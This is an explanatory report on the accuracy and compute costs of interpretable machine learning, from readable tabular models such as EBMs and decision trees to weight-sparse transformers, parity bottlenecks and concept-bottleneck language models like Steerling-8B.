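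Like COMPAS, the readable rule lists wrongly predicted a new charge more often for Black defendants than for white ones, the disparity that ProPublica had criticised. None of the optimal lists used race, even when it was available as a variable. Black defendants in these data were younger on average and had longer criminal records, and a reader can see from the rules that this is a likely cause of the disparity.

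### Sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets

Finding out which readable models are generally the most accurate requires testing them on many datasets. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared nine methods on 137 regression datasets, where the aim is to predict a number, and seven on 79 classification datasets with two classes. Their total of sixteen methods counts four kinds of model twice, because these appear on both lists. They tried up to 50 settings for each method on each split of a dataset and limited ordinary decision trees to six levels of questions.

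In regression, the ranking was stable. Explainable boosting machines (EBMs), which are generalised additive models that can also include two-variable terms, came first. The next group consisted of symbolic regression, polynomial regression with the lasso and a neural version of the additive model. Single trees, nearest-neighbour averages and plain linear models came last. The order stayed largely the same when the researchers left a quarter of the target's range out of training and tested the models on it.

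Symbolic regression fell behind on larger datasets. Billa and colleagues tripled its computing time on ten of them, but this made almost no difference. The chosen formulas stayed short however many examples there were, so the researchers blame a selection rule that penalises length. If they are right, the shortfall is approximation error.

In classification, EBMs had a slight lead and naive Bayes, a simple probability model, did badly, but the other methods' results overlapped. The researchers also tried to predict performance from dataset properties, such as size and how much the classes overlap. These properties explained 64% of the variation in average performance between regression datasets but only 28% between classification datasets, and they were little help in predicting which classifier would perform best. A lender who wants to predict default therefore has to try several readable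 models.

Billa and colleagues use the term "interpretability tax" for training time. GOSDT took about 100 times as long as ordinary greedy tree fitting and produced much smaller trees that predicted slightly less well. The extra time was manageable here because the final fit of each model was limited to 300 seconds on one processor core. More flexible methods such as EBMs also took 10 to 100 times as long as simpler ones, but because of their flexibility, not their readability. The study included no opaque models, so it cannot measure how much accuracy is lost by requiring a readable model.

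### Single trees against boosted trees

Gradient boosting, the usual opaque method for tabular data, adds up many small trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. In *XNNTAB*, Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) compared the boosting program XGBoost with a single decision tree and with logistic regression on seven datasets. They report macro F1 as a percentage. The F1 score for a class combines the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct with the share of the class's members that the model finds. Macro F1 averages these scores over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

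| Dataset | Rows | Logistic regression | Single tree | XGBoost | Tree's gap | Gap for the better readable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Churn | 10,000 | 60.1 | 73.5 | 75.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Adult | 48,842 | 78.2 | 78.7 | 81.5 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Spambase | 4,601 | 92.1 | 91.5 | 95.7 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Car | 1,728 | 35.8 | 93.2 | 97.4 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Credit | 1,000 | 70.1 | 64.5 | 71.6 | 7.1 | 1.5 |
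| Covertype | 581,012 | 47.6 | 84.4 | 94.2 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Gesture | 9,873 | 22.4 | 44.8 | 63.8 | 19.0 | 19.0 |

The tree's gap ranges from 1.5 to 19 points. Part of the gap can come from choosing the wrong kind of readable model. On the credit data, switching from a tree to logistic regression reduces the gap from 7.1 points to 1.5. Scores varied between test rounds with a standard deviation of up to 3.2 points, so the smallest gaps may be due to chance, but the gaps on Covertype and Gesture are too large for that.

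Rudin objects to judging readable models by CART, which dates from 1984. A solver might find a better tree of the same size, but it is unlikely to close a 19-point gap, because the optimal trees in the study by Billa and colleagues predicted slightly worse than greedy ones. Rudin's claim covers only data with naturally meaningful variables, and the 32 movement measurements in the Gesture data may not qualify. The gaps in the table could also understate the accuracy lost by requiring readability, because a tree fitted to half a million rows can grow too large to read unless someone limits its size.

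Elhadri and colleagues' neural network, XNNTAB, scores 63.4 on Gesture, nearly matching XGBoost. Its prediction is a weighted sum of learned features, and each feature comes with a short rule that describes when it is active. The model falls short of the full interpretability they claim, because a prediction on Gesture adds up 32 active features on average and the rules describe the features only approximately. On the Adult data, one rule covers just 24% of the training cases that strongly activate its feature. The network still computes the features, so a person applying the rules is not carrying out the model's own computation.

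### Adding pairs to an additive model

EBMs often close much of the gap while keeping a form that a person can plot. Their score for an input is

β + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_jk(x_j, x_k),

where β is a constant, each f_j is a curve for one variable, and each f_jk is a surface for a chosen pair of variables. For a lender, one curve might show how the score changes with income, and one surface might show how the effect of debt depends on age. In classification, a fixed formula converts the total into a probability.

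Boosting fits the curves by going through the variables in turn, each time adding a small tree that uses only that variable and reduces the remaining error. The trees for each variable add up to a single step-shaped curve, so the reader never has to look at the trees. A greedy search then adds the pairs of variables that most reduce the error still left. Pairs let the model represent "exactly one of these two conditions holds", which separate curves cannot, but the model still can't compute parity on three or more variables.

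In *BAM*, Koike (2026) measured how much the pairs help. The table gives the root mean squared error (lower is better) on three regression datasets.

| Model | California house prices | Hourly bike rentals | Wine quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.728 | 141.9 | 0.755 |
| EBM with curves only | 0.550 | 99.8 | 0.698 |
| EBM with pairs | 0.462 | 49.4 | 0.667 |
| XGBoost | 0.469 | 40.6 | 0.633 |

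Adding pairs closed the whole gap between curves alone and XGBoost on house prices, about 85% of it on bike rentals and about half on wine quality. On three classification datasets, the EBM with pairs did at least as well as XGBoost. But XGBoost ran with its default settings, and tuning might have improved it.

Closing the gap makes the model harder to read. By default, the EBM software includes up to five pairs per variable. For the 13 variables in the bike data, that makes 65 surfaces and 13 curves to inspect. Koike also finds that many of the learned shapes are too irregular to interpret or check against expert knowledge. In a model of Titanic survival, for instance, the curves for age and fare fluctuate so much that it is hard to see any trend.

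Koike's alternative, the bivariate additive model (BAM), uses only 15 components, each a single smooth peak or valley over two variables. Its error was higher than that of the EBM with pairs by 27% on house prices, 34% on bike rentals and 8% on wine quality. On the three classification datasets, it did about as well or slightly worse. So in regression, much of the EBM's accuracy came from details that a reader would struggle to follow.

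Koike judged readability by looking at plots and did not test it on readers. Billa and colleagues counted tree nodes and non-zero weights, which allows comparisons within one kind of model but not between a tree and an EBM. They say interpretability has no universally accepted, objective measure. The accuracy figures therefore come without evidence that anyone understood the models or made better decisions by using them.

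### Tabular foundation models

Tabular foundation models have replaced XGBoost as the strongest opaque baseline. They are neural networks that developers train, usually on millions of artificial tables, and then apply to new tables without further training. The network takes in a new table's labelled and unlabelled rows together and predicts the missing labels. *Seldon TFM family* (2026), by the company Neuralk-AI, describes a program that creates its artificial tables by drawing a random network of causes and effects, generating values from it, and picking some of them as the inputs and one as the target.

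Foundation models took the lead quickly. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 51 datasets, ranks methods by Elo, a rating based on pairwise wins. A lead of 400 points means ten expected wins for every loss, and a random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000 (*TabPFN-3*, 2026). In June 2025, a tuned ensemble of the boosting program LightGBM had 1,532 points and the foundation model TabPFNv2 had 1,414. By the end of October 2026, the foundation model *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) had reached 1,676 points but ranked only 11th. In mid-November, foundation models led the ranking, ahead of tuned tree ensembles.

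*Seldon TFM family* also reports that two of its models can solve parity on eight yes-or-no variables, for which an exact decision tree needs 256 leaves.

A higher Elo rating can reflect only a small accuracy gap, because a method that wins every comparison by a tenth of a point gets the same rating as one that wins by ten points. *TabArena* also reports differences in error. In June 2025, the best method on each dataset had an error that was on average 9.4% lower than that of tuned XGBoost. If XGBoost's error were 20%, this would add about two points to the gap between a readable model and XGBoost. That would more than double the smallest gaps in the comparison by Elhadri and colleagues but barely change the largest. The newest foundation models may add more.

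*Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ranks six models, some readable and some opaque, on regression datasets with fewer than 2,000 rows and fewer than ten variables. The foundation model TabPFN had an average rank of 1.63, where 1 is best, an EBM with four interaction terms about 2.3, XGBoost 3.30 and a single tree 4.78. The readable EBM therefore ranked between the two opaque models, TabPFN and XGBoost. Jia and colleagues used TabPFN to choose which variables the EBM would combine, so an opaque model can help to build a readable one without making the predictions itself.

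Rudin proposes that organisations introducing black boxes should also have to report the accuracy of interpretable methods. This rule would produce direct comparisons on the tasks where the choice matters, but a company could still make its black box look better by putting little effort into the interpretable model.

*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) describes an attempt to make part of a foundation model readable. The model's last step is a weighted average of the training labels, with larger weights for more similar cases. On 55 datasets, it performed about as well as other tabular foundation models. A lender could list the past borrowers behind a refusal and how much each one counted. But a large neural network computes the similarity, and the list doesn't explain why the network rated those borrowers as similar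 to the applicant.

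## What does it cost to train a neural network sparse enough to trace?

Trees and additive models can compete with neural networks on tabular data, but none comes close to a large neural network at writing text or code. Several groups have therefore kept the neural network and limited its connections, or its activity at any moment, so that a person can trace parts of the computation, though not all of it. According to published estimates for two such methods, training takes 8 to 1,000 times as much computing as training an ordinary network that predicts equally well.

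These networks are transformers, the type behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It keeps a list of numbers for each token, which two alternating kinds of layer update. Attention layers copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. The other layers, called MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), process each token separately. An MLP contains many neurons, each computing a weighted sum of its inputs and passing on a modified version of it.

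### Why ordinary networks resist reading

In an ordinary, or dense, network, almost every weight is non-zero, so each neuron influences nearly everything after it. Tracing is even harder because most neurons respond to many unrelated things. The leading explanation for these mixed responses is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network uses, such as "this word is a name".

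Two neurons can represent three features if each feature has its own direction in the plane of the two neurons' values, 120 degrees from the others. A feature's reading is the projection of those values onto its direction, with negative results counted as zero. When one feature is present, it reads 1 and the other two project to −0.5, which counts as zero, so all three readings are correct. When two are present, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme therefore works only if few features occur together, and each neuron's value mixes several features.

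In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) deliberately produced neurons that mix several features. They trained a small language model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active for any token. They then trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of these sparse MLPs. A typical dense neuron drew 80% of its activity from about 150 of the sparse MLP's neurons. One dense neuron mixed body parts, expressions of time and verbs that follow "they".

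*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves limits on this compression. Suppose a layer's weights must determine how it reorders 1,000 features. There are 1,000! possible orders, so the weights must hold at least 8,530 bits to identify one. At 8 bits per weight, that takes a square matrix with at least 33 neurons on each side, compared with 1,000 neurons if each feature has its own. In general, a layer with n neurons has about n² weights and can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to this limit for features of the form "A and B", provided only a few inputs are active at once. If a layer only has to store features, not compute them, their number can grow exponentially with n.

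For 2,048 neurons, the limit is about 380,000 features, ignoring constants. Giving each feature its own neuron would make the layer nearly 190 times as wide. It would not need many more useful weights, because an "and" of two features takes only two non-zero weights. But a square matrix of that width has about 144 billion entries, of which 760,000 would be non-zero. The extra computing burden of forbidding superposition therefore comes mainly from handling the zeros, or from avoiding having to handle them. The theorems cover simple logical tasks, so they suggest but do not prove that language models would face the same burden.

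### Features that move out of sight

In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic tried to discourage superposition with an activation function called the softmax linear unit. It multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax share, which is e raised to that input, divided by the sum of e raised to each input in the layer. With three neurons and inputs of 4, 1 and 1, the outputs are about 3.64, 0.05 and 0.05. Strong neurons suppress weak ones, which encourages the network to represent each feature with its own neuron.

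More neurons did become understandable, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe how other features stayed hidden. A pattern spread evenly over 1,000 neurons comes out about 1,000 times weaker. But the next step, layer normalisation, rescales the whole list of values to a standard size, which can make the pattern strong again. Elhage's team, quoted in *Interpretability isn’t Free*, called the change "a double-edged sword for interpretability", because someone who looked only at the clear neurons might believe they had seen everything. The writer Gwern worried that any such pressure might lead a network to look simple on the surface while doing its main computation elsewhere.

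### Setting most weights to zero

At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, restricted the connections themselves. In their sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is non-zero. Training works as follows:

1. Start with a dense network and take an ordinary training step, which adjusts every weight slightly.
2. In each weight matrix, keep the weights that are furthest from zero and set the rest to exactly zero.
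3. Repeat, reducing the proportion kept during the first half of training until it reaches the target.

A weight at zero can become non-zero again if a later training step makes it large enough. Activations are also limited: in most places in the network, only a quarter of them can be non-zero for any token.

The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. In one, the model must follow a variable's name with ".add" if the variable is a set and with "+=" if it is a string. For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit, meaning the fewest internal components that still give the correct token a probability of roughly 86% when every other component is fixed at its average value.

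Researchers compared a sparse and a dense model with the same overall prediction loss, a measure that falls as a model gives the correct next token more probability. Circuits in the sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in the dense model. Disabling a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact badly damaged performance on the circuit's task, so the network relied on it.

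The clearest circuit decides whether to close a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark:

1. Two neurons in an early MLP react to the opening mark. The first is positive for both kinds of mark, so it shows where the quotation began. The second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention unit compares a constant signal at the current token with the first neuron's signal at every earlier token. The match is strong only at the opening mark.
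3. The attention unit copies the second neuron's value from there to the current token.
4. A positive value makes a double closing mark more likely, and a negative value makes a single one more likely.

The circuit has 12 components and 9 connections, and it is about as easy to follow as the lender's three-question tree. Its two neurons and the attention channels they feed have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so a reader might have found the circuit by tracing connections, without knowing the task in advance.

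A second circuit shows that reading a circuit can help researchers predict a model's errors. To decide whether to close one bracket or two at the end of a list, the model measures nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all earlier tokens. Gao and colleagues inferred that a very long list would dilute the average and cause the model to close only one bracket when it should close two. The model made this error, and so did dense models of similar ability. However, the six main channels in this circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts that the researchers left out of their description add another 1,217. They doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without task-specific data. Each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand took about a day of a researcher's time.

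### A hundred to a thousand times the computing

If the total number of weights stays fixed, setting more of them to zero increases the model's prediction error. A larger network can compensate, but it needs more computing. When Gao and colleagues widened their models without adding non-zero weights, both the predictions and the circuits improved. They estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, for training and for use, as dense models of comparable ability.

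Part of the reason is hardware. On an Nvidia H100 chip, the units for multiplying dense matrices are about 16 times as fast as the general-purpose ones, but they need numbers in regular blocks, which scattered non-zero weights break up. When fewer than 1% of weights are non-zero, skipping the zeros on the slower units is faster, but the training method could not take advantage of this because it calculates an update for every weight, including those at zero, to decide which to keep. A chip built for sparse networks would help, but it would need extra wiring to route each weight separately, and Gao and colleagues conclude that it could never match the efficiency of dense hardware.

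They think better training methods could considerably reduce the compute required, but they still expect that weight-sparse models will never reach the frontier. Hardware is one obstacle. Another is that they have not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and even in small models some concepts remain spread over several components. They also think more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

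For this reason, the researchers see the models mainly as research specimens. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a team member describes training a new model as a downside the team accepts to get clean circuits. They hope to build sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and look for the same patterns in dense ones. They also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with linear maps to translate between them. When they switched the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark.

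### Does the circuit describe the model?

Someone reading a decision tree sees the entire model, but one of these circuits is only what remains after a search has removed everything else, and what remains can be misleading. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits on two of three language tasks, with a weaker result on the third. Drori then searched for a circuit that performs a nonsense task, which was to continue "when leo went to the woods," with "is" but continue the same sentence about Rita with "when". No sensible model does this, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 components that was right over 95% of the time. The circuit for the corresponding real task, choosing "he" or "she", had about 10 components.

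In another test, the model completes sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him" or "her". The search used only prompts in which the two names had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The full model must be using the first name, because it is right 81% of the time when both names have the same gender. Drori ran the search 100 times from different starting points. Of the 77 runs that performed well on the original prompts, many found only the wrong rule.

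Drori blames the search method and does not conclude that sparse training is a mistake. These circuits may also be worse than OpenAI's because Drori set the removed components to zero instead of their average value. Drori suspects that averages would be more faithful, but using them produced circuits of about 100 components for choosing between "he" and "she", too many to read easily.

### Explaining one weight at a time

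Another way to avoid a misleading excerpt is to try to explain every weight. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, automated this for weights sampled from the MLPs of four small models. They set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the predictions changed. A language model then wrote up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the token is 'import' or 'from'". The best rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage from removing it, and restoring it only where the rule didn't apply undid at most 25%. To exclude empty explanations, the rule could apply to no more than half of all tokens.

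| Model | Non-zero weights whose rule passes on one new text sample | Non-zero weights whose rule passes reliably across ten |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse, from Gao and colleagues | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Weight-sparse, from Drori | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, from Drori | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps. Among the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models, about a quarter have a reliable rule. But in a model with a million non-zero weights, a rate of 15% would give the reader 150,000 rules and leave 850,000 weights unexplained. Each rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes. The true share of explainable weights may be higher, because the rules can test for nearby tokens but not for meanings, such as whether a phrase refers to a person.

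### Computing the dictionary instead of storing it

A designer can also limit how many features are active at once instead of removing connections. The network passes its internal values through a bottleneck that selects a few features from a large dictionary and discards everything else. Each feature in a learned dictionary needs a stored direction, with one number for each internal value. Adding such dictionaries to every layer of one 1.3-billion-parameter network raised the total to 14.2 billion parameters, and training ran out of memory.

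In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) avoid storing the dictionary. Their ParityTransformer calculates each feature's direction from the feature's number when needed. All coordinates have the same size, and each one's sign depends on certain binary digits of that number. The sign is plus if those digits include an even number of 1s and minus if they include an odd number. Feature 5, for instance, is 101 in binary, so a coordinate that uses the first and third digits gets a plus sign, and one that uses the first and second gets a minus sign. A small fixed table lists which digits each coordinate uses, and the chip can keep this table in its fastest memory.

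Mack and colleagues chose the table so that any two directions are nearly perpendicular. With 2,048 coordinates, the overlap between two features is at most about 0.045, on a scale where identical directions score 1. The scheme can supply up to about 4.2 million such directions. To avoid checking them all, the network scores a first level of features and then only those linked to the highest-scoring ones. The directions have no meaning at first, and Mack and colleagues rely on the hypothesis that training will give each one a meaning, whichever nearly perpendicular directions they use.

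A ParityTransformer with 1.3 billion parameters reached a loss of 2.808 after training on 20 billion tokens. A dense model of the same design reached 2.828 after 3.0 billion. The interpretable model therefore needed 6.7 times as much training data to reach about the same loss. For models with about 200 million parameters, the factor was 9.4.

The bottleneck also slows the processing of each token, by a factor of 1.22 in the larger model and 1.47 in the smaller one. Multiplying the two factors for each model gives about 8 times the training compute of a dense model for the larger and 14 times for the smaller, which matches Mack and colleagues' estimate of 8 to 14 times. The same calculation gives about 19 times for a smaller model with three levels of features instead of two.

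The factor is lower at the larger size, which is encouraging, but the evidence comes from only two sizes. The comparison also stops early in the dense model's training, at three billion tokens. That is little more than two tokens per parameter, far fewer than developers normally use, and the factor could be different for a fully trained model.

The ParityTransformer takes less compute to train than a weight-sparse network, partly because it makes less of the computation readable. Its bottlenecks sit before the MLPs, so a reader can list the features that enter an MLP for a given token and look up what usually activates each one. But the MLP still processes those features with millions of dense weights, and the attention layers have no bottleneck.

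Researchers also have to name the ParityTransformer's features after training, whereas the designers of concept-based language models name the concepts in advance. Mack and colleagues compared the features with those from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that researchers train to break a finished model's activity into parts. In three standard tests, changing the model's answer took fewer edits to the ParityTransformer's features than to the autoencoders'. But a language model did better at describing when the autoencoders' features are active, scoring 0.86 and 0.89 for two types of autoencoder against 0.80 for the ParityTransformer.

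### Attempts to lower the cost

The small story model of Korznikov and colleagues suggests that limiting the number of active neurons need not require a very large increase in model size. With 8 active neurons per layer, it matched the loss of a dense model that had one-eighth as many neurons. Their fitted formula implies that reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 requires only about 2.3 times as many neurons in total. For 14 of 15 prompts, they reproduced at least 95% of the probability of the model's answer with at most 50 neurons, and the median was 12. However, the model has only five layers, and its neurons represent simple things such as loud noises or the moral at the end of a story, so the formula may not hold for models that have learned more.

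Making an existing model sparse takes much less training than training a sparse one from scratch. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaced each weight matrix in the 2019 model GPT-2 Small with the product of two sparse matrices, then adjusted the non-zero values. The result had a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a weight-sparse model trained from scratch with the same number of non-zero weights. The conversion used 20.6 million tokens and the training from scratch used 2.9 billion, although the first figure leaves out GPT-2's original training. But both models had about a third as many non-zero weights as the dense original, hundreds of times the proportion in OpenAI's sparsest models. Yan and colleagues also applied the method to a 27-billion-parameter model, but replaced only one of its matrices.

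Dense networks may also be less tangled than advocates of sparse training assume. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of a dense model's own MLP neurons can be as small as those made of sparse autoencoder features. If this holds widely, researchers could trace some behaviours without training a new model, though Drori's results are a reason to check whether such circuits describe the model's real computation.

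No one has yet shown that a weight-sparse model can grow much larger and stay readable. Gao and colleagues reported difficulty at tens of millions of non-zero weights, and Barez and colleagues put it at the same point in their survey a year later, in November 2026.

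## What does it cost to route a language model's output through named concepts?

A concept bottleneck model has named parts from the start, unlike a sparse network. Its designers choose a list of concepts, the network scores an input on each one, and a simple second step predicts the answer from those scores alone. Koh and colleagues formalised this design in 2020, according to *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026).

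### What a concept list leaves out

Suppose a network reads loan applications and scores three concepts: "steady income", "owns a home" and "has a guarantor". One training loss compares the scores with labels for each concept, and the other compares the final prediction with what the borrower did. If the final prediction is a weighted sum of the scores, a loan officer can see how much each concept added to it.

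Suppose that repayment also depends on whether the applicant is about to retire, which isn't on the list. Among applicants with the same three scores, 20% are about to retire and only 40% of those repay, while 95% of the others do. The second step gets the same scores for both groups, so its best prediction is that everyone repays, which is wrong for 16% of these applicants. A model that could use the retirement information would be wrong for 12%. The difference of four percentage points is approximation error.

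Designers can recover the lost accuracy by adding a side channel, a set of unnamed numbers that the second step may also use. The network can pass the retirement information through it, which brings the error back to 12%, but the loan officer then sees only that something unnamed lowered the score. The network might also send information about income through the side channel, leaving the named scores with little influence. Gao and colleagues describe a language model, CB-LLM, whose training is meant to prevent this by removing concept-related information from the unnamed channel.

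The named scores can also carry information that their names don't describe, a problem called concept leakage. The network might score "steady income" at 0.9 for most employees but at 0.8 for those about to retire, and the second step could use the difference. Accuracy recovers without a side channel, but the score no longer measures only steady income.

### A library of over 33,000 concepts

Three concepts might be enough for loans, but a language model needs far more. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) presents a language model with eight billion parameters and a concept layer, which the company released in February 2026. It is a diffusion language model, which generates text in blocks of 64 tokens and can fill in the tokens of a block in any order.

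*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the technical report on Steerling-8B, describes how Guide Labs built the concept library:

1. The researchers split 6.6 million documents into about 44 million short chunks, and a language model tagged each chunk with phrases describing its topic, purpose and style.
2. They sorted the 14 million different tags into 80,000 clusters with k-means and discarded about 17,000 clusters whose tags didn't belong together.
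3. A language model named the remaining clusters. After merging near-duplicates and adding labels for tone and a few other properties, the researchers had 33,732 concepts.
4. They trained a smaller model to recognise the concepts and used it to label the whole training corpus, about 11 billion chunks.

Machines therefore chose the concepts, named them and labelled the text. Whether people recognise the concepts is a separate question, which Guide Labs tested.

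### From concepts to a token

The concept layer sits between the network's last layer and the step that scores every possible token. At that point, the network has summarised the context in a list of 4,096 numbers, h. The layer splits h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε.

The named part, k, is a sum over the concepts in the library. Each concept has a learned direction, also a list of 4,096 numbers, which the layer multiplies by an activation between 0 and 1. The unnamed part, u, is the same kind of sum over 101,196 further concepts that the model learns during training. The remainder, ε, is whatever the other two parts miss. In the final version, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute at each position.

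A token's score, or logit, is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, so it splits into the same parts. Each concept contributes its activation multiplied by the match between its direction and the token's weights. If "baking" has an activation of 0.9 and a match of 2.0 with the token "oven", it adds 1.8 to the logit for "oven". If another named concept adds 0.5, the unnamed concepts add 1.2 and the remainder adds 0.3, the logit is 3.8. Switching off "baking" while holding the other parts fixed lowers the logit by exactly 1.8.

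Training combines four losses:

- **Language modelling loss** measures how well the model predicts masked tokens.
- **Concept loss** compares the activations with the labels. A label shows only that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk, so the loss uses the probability that it occurs at least once. Activations of 0.5 and 0.6 at two tokens, and 0 elsewhere, give 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8.
- **Reconstruction loss** trains the unnamed concepts to reproduce what the labelled concepts leave out of h.
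- **Independence loss** penalises correlation between the named and unnamed parts.

Training also drops the remainder at random to discourage the model from relying on it. Early in training, the model receives the labelled concepts instead of the predicted ones, which limits leakage.

### Matched runs with and without the layer

To measure how the layer affects loss, Guide Labs trained four families of models: ordinary left-to-right models and diffusion models, each with and without the layer. The networks had between 10 million and 5 billion parameters, not counting the layer. The researchers estimated which model size gave the lowest loss at each of several compute budgets, then fitted a curve to how that loss falls as compute grows. The two families in each pair used the same data and basic network, so the difference in loss between them comes from the layer and its training.

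The fitted curves imply these reductions in loss for every tenfold increase in compute:

| Type of model | Without the layer | With the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 12.9% | 14.9% |
| Diffusion | 11.5% | 15.3% |

Loss fell faster with scale in models with the concept layer than in models without it, so the layer's penalty did not grow with scale. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* concludes that the layer causes a small, fixed offset in loss, which it calls a "fixed tax".

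The faster fall probably comes from a disadvantage in the smallest models that shrinks with size, not from the layer improving large models. The library has the same number of concepts at every size, so the layer makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model but only 4% in Steerling-8B. Guide Labs expects the true long-run rate to be slower than the fitted one.

The comparison also covers a narrower range of compute than the three orders of magnitude Guide Labs describes. The target budgets rise by a factor of 17 without the layer and 31 with it, and the two ranges overlap over only a factor of ten. Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much compute as the largest of these budgets, and it has no matching model without the layer. Its loss of 2.72 was fairly close to the 2.61 predicted from the small runs, but this doesn't show how much lower the loss would have been without the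 layer.

The matched runs are therefore good evidence against a penalty that grows quickly at small scale. Guide Labs reports the offset as a change in the exponents of the fitted curves, so the runs don't give a single multiple for the interpretability tax in compute, like the 8 to 14 for the ParityTransformer.

### Why the cost may be small

The layer restricts the network much less than the original concept bottleneck does. Since ε is defined as whatever the concepts miss, the three parts always add up to h. When the finished model generates text, the layer passes on exactly what it received, so Steerling-8B discards nothing, unlike the loan model, which had to discard the retirement information. Any drawback must come from the extra training pressure on the network or the computing that the layer itself uses.

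Guide Labs also tried a stricter version without the remainder, in a network of 1.5 billion parameters. The loss was higher throughout training. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation from four options, accuracy was about 31% instead of 36%. Guessing gives 25%, so the stricter layer removed nearly half of the model's advantage over chance. The model still had its unnamed concepts, so a layer restricted to named concepts would presumably perform even worse.

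The remainder seems to matter less in the finished Steerling-8B, which often had to work without it during training. Guide Labs found that removing it only slightly affected performance on several benchmarks.

### Benchmarks against other models

Guide Labs also compared Steerling-8B with six openly available models of similar size, all trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. The table gives average scores in percent. The second column is for versions that were further trained to follow instructions and were tested on a different set of tests.

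| Model | Base version, seven benchmarks | Instruction-following version, six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base version of Steerling-8B scores about 6 points, or about 11%, below the average of the other six, which matches Guide Labs' description of "within approximately 10%". For the instruction-following versions, the gap is about 12 points, or 26%.

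Neither gap isolates the concept layer's effect on performance, because the models also differ in compute, training data and design. Any of these could account for the gap or hide a larger one. The web version of *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* puts LLaDA's compute at about twice that of Steerling-8B and LLaMA3's at about 16 times, yet LLaDA has the higher base score. LLaDA is the closest comparison because it is also a diffusion model, but it too was trained on different data.

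Steerling-8B's training shows how much such differences matter. In the first stage, its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak, which Guide Labs attributes to a schedule that masked too much of the text. The data also contained little mathematics or code. A second stage of 150 billion tokens, with less masking and more mathematics and code, raised MMLU from 29.8% to 46.4% and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 14.0% to 44.4%. The concept layer was in place throughout, so these changes had other causes.

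### Do larger models become easier to read?

In the scaling runs, four measures of interpretability improved with compute for both types of model: concept loss, independence loss, concept contribution and alignment. Concept contribution is the share of a token's logit that comes from concepts rather than the remainder. Alignment is a language model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the tokens that a concept's direction most promotes fit the concept's name.

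Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) separates the effects of model size and data. Larger models recognised the labelled concepts better and kept the named and unnamed parts more distinct, while more data mainly improved alignment. The effect of size is notable because people often assume that larger networks are harder to interpret. But the result applies to the concept layer, and none of the four measures tests whether the rest of the network becomes easier to follow.

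The evidence is weakest for the separation of named and unnamed concepts. A curve based on compute alone predicted an independence loss of 2.16 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was better, at 1.55. A fit that treats size and data separately explains more of the variation between the small models, but the actual loss was much worse than the 0.62 it predicted. Instruction training then raised the loss to 2.86.

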